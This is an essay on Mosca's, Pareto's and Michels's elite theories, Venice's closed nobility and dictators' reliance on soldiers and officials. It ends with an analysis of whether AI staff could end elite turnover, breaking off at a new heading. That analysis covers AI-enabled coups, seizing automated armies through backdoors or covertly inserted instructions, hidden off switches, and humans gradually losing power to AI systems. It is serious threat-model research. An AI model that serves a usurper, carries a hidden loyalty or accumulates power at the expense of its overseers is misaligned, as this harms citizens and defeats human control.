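Which minority rules depends on what Mosca called political forces, or whatever brings influence in a society. Skill at arms matters most where war is constant, land where nearly everyone farms, and money where people trade. Mosca's *On the Ruling Class* (1939), an excerpt from chapter II of the English translation, adds religion and learning. The Druids of Gaul knew the Greek alphabet but made their pupils memorise the sacred texts, which kept them from everyone else. Egyptian scribes and Chinese mandarins reached office by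 learning scripts that took years to master. Mosca suspected that these scripts were useful partly because examiners could easily grade how well candidates knew them.

Mosca also believed in an art of governing, and thought the Roman senate, the Venetian nobility and the English aristocracy were good at it. But he noticed that skill in this art had never been the usual way for an outsider to gain office, because it is very hard to judge in someone who has not yet governed. Friedrich later raised much the same objection to Pareto. The objection is weaker against Mosca, because his theory depends on what rulers control, and historians can measure troops, land and money.

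Mosca thought that every ruling class tends to become hereditary in practice, whatever the law says. Open examinations don't prevent this, because most families can't afford the long preparation and have no relatives who can guide a candidate. Elections don't prevent it either. He pointed to the many members of the English, French and Italian parliaments who were sons, nephews or sons-in-law of deputies.

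Some of Mosca's contemporaries, including the sociologist Ludwig Gumplowicz, attributed this advantage to race. Mosca replied that if fitness to rule were inherited and accumulated over generations, old ruling classes would become steadily harder to dislodge, which they plainly don't. He preferred to credit upbringing. The Ottomans trained kidnapped Greek boys into feared soldiers, and the French middle class, which was not known for courage before 1789, went on to produce excellent officers. This is also a problem for Pareto, because if institutions can teach courage, a ruling class that has lost it might recover by changing how it trains its sons.

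### How a service loses its value

In section 8 of the chapter, Mosca explains why ruling classes fall. When a new source of wealth appears, knowledge becomes more useful, or a new religion or set of ideas spreads, the make-up of the ruling class changes. A class declines when it no longer has a use for the abilities that brought it to power, when it can no longer provide its old services, or when those services matter less. A class that can no longer provide its services may have decayed, as Pareto would say, so his theory and Mosca's overlap.

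Mosca's theory needs a condition he left implicit, that a service protects a ruling class only while society can't easily get it from someone else. His Roman example shows why, though it is more complicated than he suggests. He wrote that the aristocracy declined when it was no longer the only source of senior officers, administrators and provincial governors. The third-century emperors still needed generals, but they kept senators out of military command because they feared that a senator with an army might seize the throne. The senators lost their monopoly while demand for the service stayed high, and they lost it partly because they had already lost power to the emperors.

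Mosca compared history to the weather, which alternates between calm and storms. Where beliefs, techniques and trade stay the same for centuries, the same families hold power and nobody disputes it. Then war, discovery or foreign commerce brings in new wealth and ideas, and energetic people climb from the bottom to the top. Their example encourages others, so people keep rising even after the original upheaval ends. Once things settle, the newcomers develop a group spirit, learn to monopolise the qualifications for office and come to think of their position as a right. Mosca thought the United States was still open to newcomers, and that its many self-made men encouraged "the illusion that democracy is a fact".

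### The political formula

Rulers also have to give people a reason to obey. Mosca used the term "political formula" for the principle a ruling class uses to justify its power. A king may claim to rule by the grace of God, and an elected president by the will of the people. Mosca took neither claim literally, but he denied that formulas were just tricks to fool the masses. He argued that people want to feel they are obeying a principle, not just force, and that rulers who ignore this put their power at risk.

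A political formula works only while people believe it. Louis XVI was anointed at Reims in 1775, and seventeen years later the National Convention abolished the monarchy in the name of the nation. Rulers can sometimes survive such a change by adopting the new formula, as Karimov did in Uzbekistan when he replaced communism with national independence.

### Why Mosca wanted a mixture

The second part of the *Elementi* sorts governments by where authority comes from and where the rulers come from. Under what Mosca called the autocratic principle, officials receive their authority from someone above them. Under the liberal principle they receive it from below, from the governed or some portion of them. The aristocratic tendency is the pull towards filling the ruling class with the children of its present members. The democratic tendency is the pull towards renewing it from the classes below.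 Either principle can go with either tendency:

| | Recruitment mostly by birth (aristocratic) | Recruitment mostly from below (democratic) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority from above (autocratic) | A king who picks his ministers from a hereditary nobility | The Catholic Church, in which a peasant's son could become a bishop |
| Authority from below (liberal) | Venice, where a closed nobility elected the doge, its head of state | A republic with a wide franchise and many self-made politicians |

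"Democratic" in this scheme refers to recruitment and has nothing to do with voting.

New World Encyclopedia's *Gaetano Mosca* describes Mosca's ideal as partly autocratic and partly liberal, with the aristocratic tendency tempered by "gradual but continuous renewal". A ruling class that admits nobody loses touch with the political forces growing up outside it, but one that anyone can enter at any moment spends its time fighting over places and can't hand on experience. Similarly, officials who depend wholly on a monarch or wholly on voters flatter those they depend on.

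Mosca also argued that where landowners, businessmen, clergy, soldiers and officials each hold some power, each group can stop the others from abusing theirs. He called the resulting legal protection juridical defence, and thought it vanished when one group absorbed all the rest. In December 1925 he spoke in the Italian Senate against a bill that freed Mussolini from answering to parliament. He said he had criticised parliamentary government all his life but now regretted its passing.

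### Michels on organisation

Mosca assumed that only minorities organise. Robert Michels asked what happens when the majority does too. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party in the world to reach a million members. He knew it well as an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). Because the party was committed to equality, it should have been the large organisation most likely to avoid rule by a few, but Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that it had failed to do so.

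His argument starts from the party's size. Hundreds of thousands of members can't meet in one place, and even if they could, they couldn't settle each day's business, such as what a newspaper should print or whether a strike fund should pay out. So they elect delegates. The work requires some knowledge of law, accounts and parliamentary procedure, so the party comes to rely on full-time officials. After ten years these officials know far more than the members. They also edit the party's newspapers, draw up its agendas and manage its money. The members could vote them out, but few come to meetings, many are grateful, and a replacement would have to learn everything from the beginning.

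Meanwhile the officials' own interests change. A metalworker who has become an editor or a deputy does not want to go back to the factory and will hesitate to support a general strike that could endanger the organisation that pays him. Michels called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy. Jacobin accepts that large parties at least tend to fall under the control of their professionals, and adds that workers who become full-time politicians usually stop being working class. A workers' party can therefore bring new people into the ruling class while leaving its own members with little say.

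In August 1914 the party's deputies voted to fund the war, after years of resolutions against militarism. That looks like what Michels predicted, but many ordinary members supported the war too. A better test is whether any large organisation has avoided oligarchy. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes one that did, the International Typographical Union, which represented American printers. It had two permanent parties that regularly replaced each other in office. Printers were well paid, so a defeated officer could return to his trade without losing much, and they mixed socially, so opponents of the leadership could find one another. The union is a counterexample to Michels's iron law of oligarchy, although Lipset and his co-authors regarded it as a rare exception.

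Michels also amended Pareto. He wrote in *Political Parties* that old elites are seldom simply replaced. They usually attract and absorb the newcomers, making them more like themselves. In imperial Germany, rich industrialists bought country estates and sought titles, and in 1879 many of them joined the landowners in supporting tariffs on iron and grain. If Michels is right, complete displacement, as in Russia after 1917, is unusual. Counting new names at the top would then exaggerate how much has changed, because some of the newcomers will have adopted the old elite's interests.

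### Where Mosca and Pareto part

Pareto attributes the fall of a ruling class to changes in the rulers themselves, while Mosca attributes it to changes in what society needs from them. If a ruling class stayed brave and shrewd but its services lost their value, Pareto would expect it to survive and Mosca would expect it to fall. If the class went soft while nothing else in society changed, Pareto would expect a revolution and Mosca would expect the class to stay in power.

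Japan went through something like both. The samurai, a hereditary warrior class, governed it under the Tokugawa shoguns from 1603. From about 1640 they had hardly any wars to fight, and many became salaried officials. Peasants often rioted, but for two centuries no fighting men from below rose to replace the samurai. This fits Mosca's theory better than Pareto's.

After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan suddenly needed modern guns, factories and a mass army. Samurai from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868. Their new government introduced conscription in 1873 and ended the samurai's hereditary stipends in 1876. In 1877 thousands of Satsuma samurai rebelled. They were as willing to fight and die as Pareto's lions, but an army made up largely of conscripts destroyed them.

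Pareto could fairly reply that the shogunate fell to domains with strong military traditions. Michels could point out that the men who abolished the samurai's privileges were mostly samurai, and that other samurai filled the new ministries and the officer corps. Still, Pareto's theory does not easily explain why the class lost its legal position while many of its members kept their courage.

Mosca's theory also has a weakness. After a class has fallen, it is easy to claim that its services had lost their value, just as it is easy to claim that its members had gone soft. But the services a class provided before it fell can be checked. Many of Venice's records survive, for example, so historians can find out who commanded its ships and who paid for them.

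### Venice after 1297

Mosca cited Venice as an example, writing that its nobility declined when nobles stopped commanding galleys and spending most of their lives trading and fighting at sea. For *International Trade and Institutional Change*, the economists Puga and Trefler have since assembled the names of 8,178 men elected to the Great Council between 1261 and 1296, along with trading contracts and 6,959 noble marriages.

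Before the closure, families moved in and out of the council quickly. In the early 1260s, 162 families held seats. Thirty years later, 47 of them had none, and 50 new families held 13% of the seats. Most of the newcomers were engaged in long-distance trade. One reason was a contract called the colleganza, under which an investor in Venice supplied the capital and a travelling merchant took the goods abroad. Usually the traveller kept a quarter of any profit and the investor bore any loss of capital, so a man without money could get rich by sailing. Some old families declined, including the Falier, who had given Venice two doges but dropped from sixth place to seventeenth in number of seats.

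Venice's leading families put forward four motions to restrict membership of the council, all of which failed. In February 1297 they carried a fifth, which made re-election close to automatic for men who had sat in the previous four years. By 1323 a man could take a seat only if his father and grandfather had been members. Mosca had argued that families claim a legal right to rule only after they have monopolised power in practice, because otherwise the claim would provoke bitter resistance. The Venetian families made the claim while their hold on power was weakening, and resistance followed. A commoner named Boccono and eleven associates forced their way into the council's chambers in 1300, and armed rebels converged on St Mark's Square in 1310. Historians disagree about whether the rebels of 1310 were fighting the closure or pursuing feuds between clans.

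The council survived by repressing its opponents and admitting people who might otherwise have led them. Within a month of the 1310 rising, it created the Council of Ten, which developed into a powerful security service. Of the 257 families on the council in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure. Michels described this kind of merger, but here the terms were unequal. Puga and Trefler found that none of the families who first gained seats during the closure became important in the marriage network of the 1400s. The best-connected tenth of families in that network all came from the top quarter of seat-holders before 1297.

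The nobles next closed the best of the trade. A law of 1324 forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which shut out the poor. By 1329 only nobles could bid to operate the state galleys on the eastern routes, which carried silk, spices and bullion. The surviving colleganza contracts show the effect on commoners, meaning merchants whose families had no seat on the council between 1261 and 1323:

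| Period | Surviving contracts | Share involving a commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 51% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 3% |

The drop is probably a little exaggerated. All 34 of the late contracts come from one notary, a priest whose earlier contracts had involved commoners only 16% of the time. Commoners also kept trading in bulk goods on less profitable routes. But turnover on the council fell too. Families dropped out at a rate of 1.2% a year before the closure and 0.14% a year between 1323 and 1500, even though the plague must have wiped out some families.

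Closure also helped to end the service that Mosca thought had kept the nobles in power. The galley trade passed to fewer and fewer of them, and between 1495 and 1529 thirty people from 17 families owned 38% of the shares. Puga and Trefler cite the historian Doris Stöckly, who argues that this monopoly drove other nobles away from the sea. By the middle of the sixteenth century, industry mattered more to the Venetian economy than shipping. Ottoman expansion and the Portuguese route round Africa hurt Venetian trade, but the richest nobles also did some of the damage themselves by shutting out competitors, whereas Mosca wrote as if the demand for a ruling class's services changed for reasons outside its control.

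Even so, the republic lasted another two and a half centuries. The nobles had other work by then: they governed mainland cities, served as judges and commanded the war fleet. Poor nobles had a reason to stay loyal, because laws passed between 1380 and 1420 reserved certain government posts for them.

The class was shrinking, however. In *The Decline of the Venetian Nobility as a Ruling Class* (1962), James C. Davis traced a fall from about 2,500 adult noblemen in the mid-sixteenth century to little more than 1,000 by 1797. Many families let only one son marry, to keep the estate whole. The sale of seats in the seventeenth century brought in new families for a while. In 1775 the republic invited up to forty noble families from the mainland to join the council that Boccono had died trying to reopen, but only about ten came forward. This is the best evidence in Venice's history for Mosca's view,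 since the lack of applicants was visible more than twenty years before the republic fell.

In May 1797, with French troops at the edge of the lagoon, the council voted to dissolve itself. Its long survival refutes the idea that closure soon leads to revolution, because no revolt from inside Venice came close to overthrowing it after 1355. Mosca's theory isn't refuted, because he set no deadline, but that is a fault in the theory, since a prediction that a closed class will fall some day is compatible with any amount of stability. The council's end is also poor evidence that closure is fatal, since French armies overthrew the Dutch Republic and the kingdom of Naples in the same decade. Closure probably did make the Venetian nobility smaller and less useful, but so slowly that the French arrived before anyone could see whether it would have brought the council down.

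### Elite theory as a theory of democracy

Hugo Drochon, a political theorist at the University of Nottingham, thinks that open elites make a country democratic. His *Elites and Democracy* (2026) draws on Mosca, Pareto and Michels for a theory he calls dynamic democracy. He argues that the people as a whole never rule, but that rising elites can keep challenging established ones. According to New Books Network's *Elites and Democracy*, he believes that real change comes when social movements interact with elite institutions such as parties. For example, a union leader with a large membership may force a government to change its policy and give people like him a place in it. Britain's first Labour cabinet would fit this description.

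Michels's work offers the most natural support for this view, and Drochon had already connected him with it in an earlier article, *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*. Near the end of *Political Parties*, Michels retells a fable about a dying peasant who tells his sons treasure is buried in his field. They dig everywhere and find none, but the digging improves the soil. Michels thought the search for democracy did good in the same way. He later gave up on democracy and joined Mussolini's party.

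The case for Mosca as a democrat rests on his wish for steady renewal and for a balance among social groups. Jackson (2021), in *‘Disfigurations’ of Democracy?*, discusses Maurice Finocchiaro's interpretation of him as a "democratic elitist". That label depends heavily on what "democratic" means, since the Catholic Church was democratic by Mosca's own definition. Natasha Piano (2020) reads the three theorists as warning that elections can give power to the rich, and groups them under the heading "Pessimism Constrains Plutocracy".

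*Rediscovering a Dynamic Elite?*, a hostile summer 2026 review of Drochon's book in American Affairs, objects to the idea of a rising elite. The reviewer argues that observers look at who won and then describe the winners as having been rising, and that groups don't rise first and compete for power afterwards. That is a fair warning to anyone using Mosca's political forces to explain a revolution after the event. But Venice shows that a group can be visibly rising and still lose. Commoners took part in half of the surviving colleganza contracts of the mid-thirteenth century, and within a hundred years the nobles had shut them out of the most profitable trade.

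The reviewer also sees no reason why a closed elite can't last, provided its heirs have to pass some test, such as an examination or military service. The reviewer's example is China, whose dynasties generally lasted two or three centuries. That example is doubtful because China's examinations let in outsiders as well as testing heirs. Venice would have been a better one. Drochon can still answer that lasting a long time doesn't make a regime democratic, since most Venetians had no vote in the council for the five centuries that its nobles kept it closed. He can defend openness because it gives more people a chance at power, but the history of Venice makes it hard to argue that a ruling class can't survive without it.

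## Rulers whose soldiers and officials cannot desert them

The Venetian nobles shut outsiders out of their council, but they still needed other people to row their galleys, guard their prisons and keep their accounts. The argument that AI would end the circulation of elites begins with the loss of that dependence on staff. Its four premises, in full, are:

1. No desertion. Once AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler no longer has human staff who might refuse an order, walk out or join a coup.
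2. No need for outsiders. Rulers can get whatever ability they lack from AI, so they have no reason to admit able people from below.
3. No effective challenge. The people shut out can't organise or fight well enough to unseat the rulers.
4. No break at death. A ruler's death gives rivals no opening, because the AI staff carry on with the same aims or under a chosen heir.

If all four premises are true, no group inside the country can join the ruling class or replace it. The second rules out gradual recruitment, and the other three rule out sudden displacement. None of them rules out foreign conquest, which ended the Venetian republic, so the argument must also assume that no foreign power is strong enough to invade.

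### Who makes the argument

The premises come from several writers, who accept different parts of the argument with different degrees of confidence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman come closest to making the whole argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of aims for millions of years or longer. They claim only that this would be feasible, and only briefly discuss whether anyone would want to do it. They are confident that computers could preserve a set of aims without error, and that an institution which already dominated the world could suppress its challengers. They are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to the aims.

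Finnveden and colleagues also divide past rebellions into two kinds. In one, essential supporters such as the army launched or allowed a coup. In the other, rebels won even though the regime's supporters opposed them throughout. Replacing human supporters with AI that shares the institution's goal would eliminate the first kind. Only a large gap in power between the regime and its population would prevent the second. The no-desertion premise therefore requires only that machines do the supporters' jobs and follow orders, not that the regime have overwhelming military strength.

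The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the military version of the claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They write that a dictator could build a force of drones and robots "designed to follow orders with total loyalty". They list this among several ways AI could concentrate power, and they don't put a probability on it. They add that a regime could keep a copy of a loyal AI model and go on replacing its workforce with fresh copies, which also bears on the fourth premise.

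Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are more concerned with how someone might take power than with how long he would keep it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they warn that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of an established democracy. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar explained that anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country now needs many people to cooperate, and that she expects that limit to disappear. She added that if AI stayed at its present level forever, she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power.

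Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, accept much of the first premise but reach a different conclusion. They argue that security forces restrain a government because they can overthrow it or let others do so, and because they can refuse particular orders, either as an organisation or as individuals. Automation weakens both restraints. But they think a human ruling class might still gradually lose power, to the AI systems rather than to other people, while politicians stay in office and sign what their systems recommend.

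### How dictators lose power

The political scientist Milan Svolik has collected the best-known evidence that rulers need to fear their own side. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. That leaves out those who died naturally or left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them fell:

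| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

He defines insiders as members of the leader's inner circle, the government or the forces of repression. He calls all such removals coups, whether or not soldiers took part.

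The table probably understates how much rulers depend on their staff. Svolik's main example of an uprising is Romania in December 1989. Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest, the crowd turned on him, and he ordered his security forces to disperse it. Protests spread, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and a firing squad soon executed him and his wife. The protests began his fall, but he might have survived if the army had kept shooting. Some of the other uprisings in the table must have succeeded for the same reason.

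On the other hand, the table overstates how often insiders bring in a new ruling class. When Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the leader changed but the same party went on ruling through the same offices. The officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966 banned his party, which is closer to a change of ruling group. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) help to separate the two kinds of removal. Their data cover every breakdown of an autocratic regime between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, including how it collapsed and whether a democracy or another autocracy followed. They exclude palace coups that leave the regime standing. Insider removals show that rulers depend on the people around them, but many did not bring in a new ruling class.

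A few dictators have already escaped this danger without AI. Svolik calls them established autocrats, meaning rulers who have gathered so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. They include Stalin after his purges, Saddam Hussein, Muammar Gaddafi and Fidel Castro. They tended to rule for decades, and none fell to his inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam, an uprising overthrew Gaddafi, and Castro retired. Their careers suggest that safety from insiders makes a ruler last longer but leaves him exposed to other threats. AI staff might protect a ruler better, since these men's ordinary soldiers could still desert, as whole units of Gaddafi's army did when they joined the rebels in 2011.

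### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders cut off the president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday house in Crimea. The next morning they announced that an emergency committee had taken charge of the country. Its eight members included the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, and the interior minister, Boris Pugo. Together these three controlled nearly all the country's armed forces, and they sent several thousand troops and hundreds of armoured vehicles into Moscow.

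Boris Yeltsin, who had won the Russian republic's presidential election in June, went to the Russian parliament building, climbed on a tank and called the committee's actions illegal. Crowds built barricades around him. Major Sergei Yevdokimov, who commanded a tank battalion outside, brought some of his tanks over to the defenders.

The committee planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August, with Alpha, the KGB's anti-terrorist unit, in the lead. Alpha's officers inspected the barricades and concluded that they could get in only by killing a great many people. They also remembered Vilnius, where Alpha had helped to storm the television tower in January. More than a dozen civilians had died there, and nobody in Moscow would admit to giving the order. The officers refused to attack. The commander of the paratroops, Pavel Grachev, was in touch with Yeltsin's side, and the head of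 the air force urged Yazov to withdraw.

Those involved later disagreed about who had refused what, and whether Kryuchkov ever gave a final order, but no assault took place. Yazov withdrew the troops on 21 August, and Gorbachev flew back to Moscow that night. By the end of the year the Communist Party had lost power and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

### Beijing, June 1989

Two years earlier, the Chinese government also had trouble with its army, though it got its way in the end. It declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May 1989, after weeks of student-led protests in Tiananmen Square. General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, had already refused to lead his men into the city on a spoken order. Seven retired senior officers signed a letter asking the army to stay out. When the first troops arrived, crowds surrounded their lorries, and after a few days the soldiers withdrew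 without shooting.

Deng Xiaoping, who headed the party's Central Military Commission, could replace Xu. The army arrested Xu, a court martial later sent him to prison for five years, and other officers led the 38th. For the second attempt, commanders drew on armies from several parts of China, perhaps 200,000 men in all. On the night of 3 June they advanced on the square with live ammunition and fired at the people who blocked their way. The 38th did some of the worst killing. A few units still hung back, and on 4 June the 28th Group Army let crowds burn dozens of its vehicles rather than fight its way through. The party kept power and has governed China ever since. The government put the dead at about 300, soldiers included, while other estimates run from several hundred to a few thousand.

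Both armies had officers who did not want to shoot their own people. In Moscow, officers who refused could join an elected president who had his own government and who, by the second night, looked as if he might win. In Beijing, they had no leader to join. The party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed martial law, but he had already lost the argument and soon lost his post. An officer who refused there acted alone, and the army could replace him and carry on.

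Machines that obeyed Deng would have brought the Chinese government the same victory two weeks earlier. They could have changed the outcome in Moscow only by obeying Yazov and Kryuchkov, which would have helped eight conspirators remove a president. An army that can't desert its ruler also can't desert a usurper who gains control of it. Which of the two it would obey in the first place depends on whether its designers built it to serve a person, an office or the law.

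Soldiers who refuse orders have brought down rulers, but they have also stopped many plots against rulers. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010. About half failed, though some of those failed for other reasons. A plotter who relies on human troops has to persuade many people to follow him, while one who uses automated troops might not have to persuade anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse list ways he could take over such a force, including a cyber-attack, a hidden backdoor, or instructions that an insider secretly adds to the system. AI staff would therefore end turnover only if stealing control of them were harder than winning over human soldiers has been.

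### Why supporters stay loyal

Deng could survive a general's refusal because he had many other generals. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built selectorate theory around this advantage in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory has two main quantities. The selectorate, S, is everyone eligible to have a say in choosing the leader and to become one of his supporters. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* (2020) defines the winning coalition, W, as the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, S might be the party's members and W a few hundred officials and officers.

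A leader can win support with public goods, such as roads and honest courts, which benefit everyone, or with private goods, such as money and jobs, which only his supporters receive. Private goods are cheaper when W is small. A simplified version of the theory leaves out public goods and shows how much the leader has to pay.

Suppose the spoils of office are worth R a year. A challenger tries to win over one of the leader's supporters by promising to spend all of R on a new coalition of the same size, so that each member would get R/W. But the supporter can't count on a place in it, because the challenger will need only W people and has S to choose from. His chance of a place is W/S. What he can expect from deserting is therefore

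(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S.

The leader has to pay each of his W supporters only that much to keep them. His total bill is R × W/S, and he keeps a share of the spoils equal to 1 − W/S. If the spoils are worth $1 billion a year, the results look like this:

| Supporters needed (W) | People eligible (S) | Deserter's chance of a place | Pay per supporter | Share the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | 99.9% |
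| 8 | 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | $1,000 | 99.9992% |
| 8 | 10 | 80% | $100 million | 20% |

The leader in the first row keeps nearly everything because any supporter who betrays him will probably end up with nothing. The leader in the last row has to give away 80% of the spoils, since almost anyone who deserts him will find a place with his successor.

No real dictator holds an army together by paying each general $1,000. Supporters cost more than the simple formula suggests because, in the full theory, a challenger can guarantee places to the people whose help he needs to take over, and they face the risk of being dropped only afterwards. But a larger selectorate still makes supporters cheaper. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* describes how supporters in a large selectorate stay loyal because they fear exclusion from future coalitions, which lets leaders do less for them and still survive.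 LessWrong's *Selectorate Theory* lists five rules for rulers from *The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular version of the theory, and one of them rests on the same reasoning. It says that a large selectorate supplies replacements for dissenters, which Xu's fate illustrates fairly well.

The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the original results disappear once the analysis properly controls for how democratic a country is. Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson (2015) found the theory of limited use for explaining differences among dictatorships, partly because researchers have only crude measures of W and S. The formula therefore indicates which way loyalty should move when W or S changes, but the percentages are not forecasts.

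### A handful of controllers

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite *The Logic of Political Survival* when they argue that loyal AI would let leaders rely on a much smaller coalition. In the table, this is the move from the first row to the second. W falls from 1,000 to 8, S stays at a million, and the leader becomes slightly more secure than he already was.

AI staff might also shrink S, which would make the leader less secure. This is an inference from the theory, not one of its established results. Deng could replace a general because thousands of other officers had trained for the same work. If AI commands the troops, there are no other officers. The leader then needs the support of the controllers, who might be a president, a defence minister, the head of the agency that runs the systems and a few people who must approve any change to the systems' instructions. Hardly anyone else has the access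 or knowledge to replace them. This would put the leader in the third row, where a controller who changes sides has little to fear.

Soviet politics offers a rough parallel. In June 1957 the Presidium, the party's highest committee, voted seven to four to remove Khrushchev as leader. He insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could dismiss him. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, had its members flown to Moscow in military aircraft, and they kept Khrushchev in office and expelled his main opponents from the leadership. If the Presidium had been the whole selectorate, its vote would have removed him.

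A ruler who understood this would try to keep S large. He could, for example, make every controller's authority revocable and let any of a million party members take it over. But somebody has to decide when to revoke it. If a committee decides, its members are the controllers whose support he needs. If the ruler alone decides, he needs no one's support, so W is zero and he gets everything under the formula. The first premise is therefore strongest when one person controls the AI staff and weaker when a small group does.

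It is difficult for one member of a ruling group to take sole power, because the others can see it coming. Svolik argues that a dictator's allies can restrain him only by threatening to replace him, and that they sometimes hesitate because they aren't sure a rebellion would succeed. That is how a man like Stalin can start as first among equals and end up with power his allies can't check, although Svolik expects this to be rare. Any defence minister would be alarmed by a plan to put the whole army under one man's instructions, but might not be alarmed by a series of software contracts that had the same effect. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant group could also secure its position gradually, first for decades and then for centuries.

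A small group might also be more peaceful than the formula implies. *Guarding the Guardians* presents a formal model in which any group can rebel, including some or all of the people in power, and rebels weigh what they would get as the new incumbents. In equilibrium no rebellions occur, because the incumbents divide power and resources so that rebelling is unattractive. Eight controllers who each receive a tenth of the spoils may be content. In that case the formula predicts a costly coalition, with infighting only when someone miscalculates or gets greedy.

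They would also need to trust one another. Svolik thinks dictatorships are so violent at the top partly because no independent authority can enforce a bargain between the dictator and his allies. AI might be able to enforce one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could verifiably bind their automated armies to a treaty, even one that both came to regret. A group of controllers could try the same thing, with AI staff that refuse any order to attack a member of the group. Hadshar suggested to Qureshi that AI might similarly enforce a division of resources between powers forever, but said it wasn't clear this was technically possible. If it is, the main reason to expect a few controllers to turn on one another disappears.

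Even if the controllers did turn on one another, the quarrel might not let anybody new in, because the winner could come from the same small group as the loser. In the past, quarrels among rulers have mattered to outsiders because the losing side sought their help. In 508 BC the Athenian aristocrat Cleisthenes was losing a struggle with a rival, Isagoras, and turned to the common people. He won with their support, and his reforms gave them a much larger part in government. A losing controller would gain less from such an alliance, because ordinary people could no longer supply an army that mattered, and he would do better to look for someone who could break into his rival's systems.

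### Engineers, chips and data centres

One objection to the first premise is that a ruler who replaces his soldiers and officials with AI comes to depend on whoever keeps the AI running. The engineers who maintain the models, the technicians who run the data centres, and the companies that make the chips could all refuse to cooperate.

Oil states have already gone through something like this. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that a government with its own income can ignore its taxpayers. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith extend selectorate theory to revolutions and likewise find that a government's source of revenue helps determine whether it appeases potential revolutionaries or suppresses their freedom to organise. But while oil money made the shah of Iran less dependent on millions of taxpayers, it made him far more dependent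 on some tens of thousands of oil workers. In the autumn of 1978 those workers went on strike against him. Production fell from nearly six million barrels a day to well under one million by the end of the year, and soldiers could not do the specialists' jobs. The shah left the country in January.

Suppliers of military technology have refused too, and they can do so even when a weapon has no crew to desert. In September 2022 Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with unmanned boats steered through Starlink, a satellite network owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk turned down a request to provide coverage there, and the attack failed.

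Some people want to preserve that kind of veto. Hadshar imagined a well-meaning company that hides an off switch in its systems in case a government uses them to seize power. But she noted that audits for hidden loyalties, meant to stop companies from staging coups, would also find that switch. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, so that no single government or company controls all of them.

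How much these people can achieve by refusing depends on how easily the ruler can replace them, as it did for Xu. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let its contract lapse, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors. Chipmakers are harder to replace. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. But a refusal to sell chips would work slowly, because the ones already in a ruler's data centres would run for years, more than long enough to put down a revolt.

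The usual reply is that AI could do this work too. This follows from the assumption by Finnveden and colleagues that AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a human, which would include repairing servers and running a chip factory. If so, the objection shows only that rulers would depend on people for longer in some jobs than in others. But to stop depending on people, a ruler would have to control automated mines, power stations and factories as well as an automated army, and the chip industry is currently spread over so many countries that no government controls all of it. Until one does, foreign suppliers can weaken a ruler, although they can't easily choose who replaces him.

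Automation also depends at first on people who can still refuse to cooperate. Engineers would have to build machines that make officers unnecessary, and officers would have to accept those machines. Both groups are well placed to stop the process early on, while the machines still can't manage without them, but at that stage they may have little idea where it is heading.

A ruler needs only enough obedient machines to defeat whoever refuses his orders, and in Moscow the refusal that counted most came from a single KGB unit. There is no public evidence that any army has reached that point. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes autonomous drones and missiles, along with command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes sequences of strikes to soldiers. The American military plans to connect its forces through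 such software to help commanders decide faster, not to decide for them, and government auditors have told the Pentagon that it still needs a framework for measuring progress. A president who ordered these forces to storm a parliament would still have to find officers willing to do it.

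## Whether AI staff would serve a person, an office, the law or themselves

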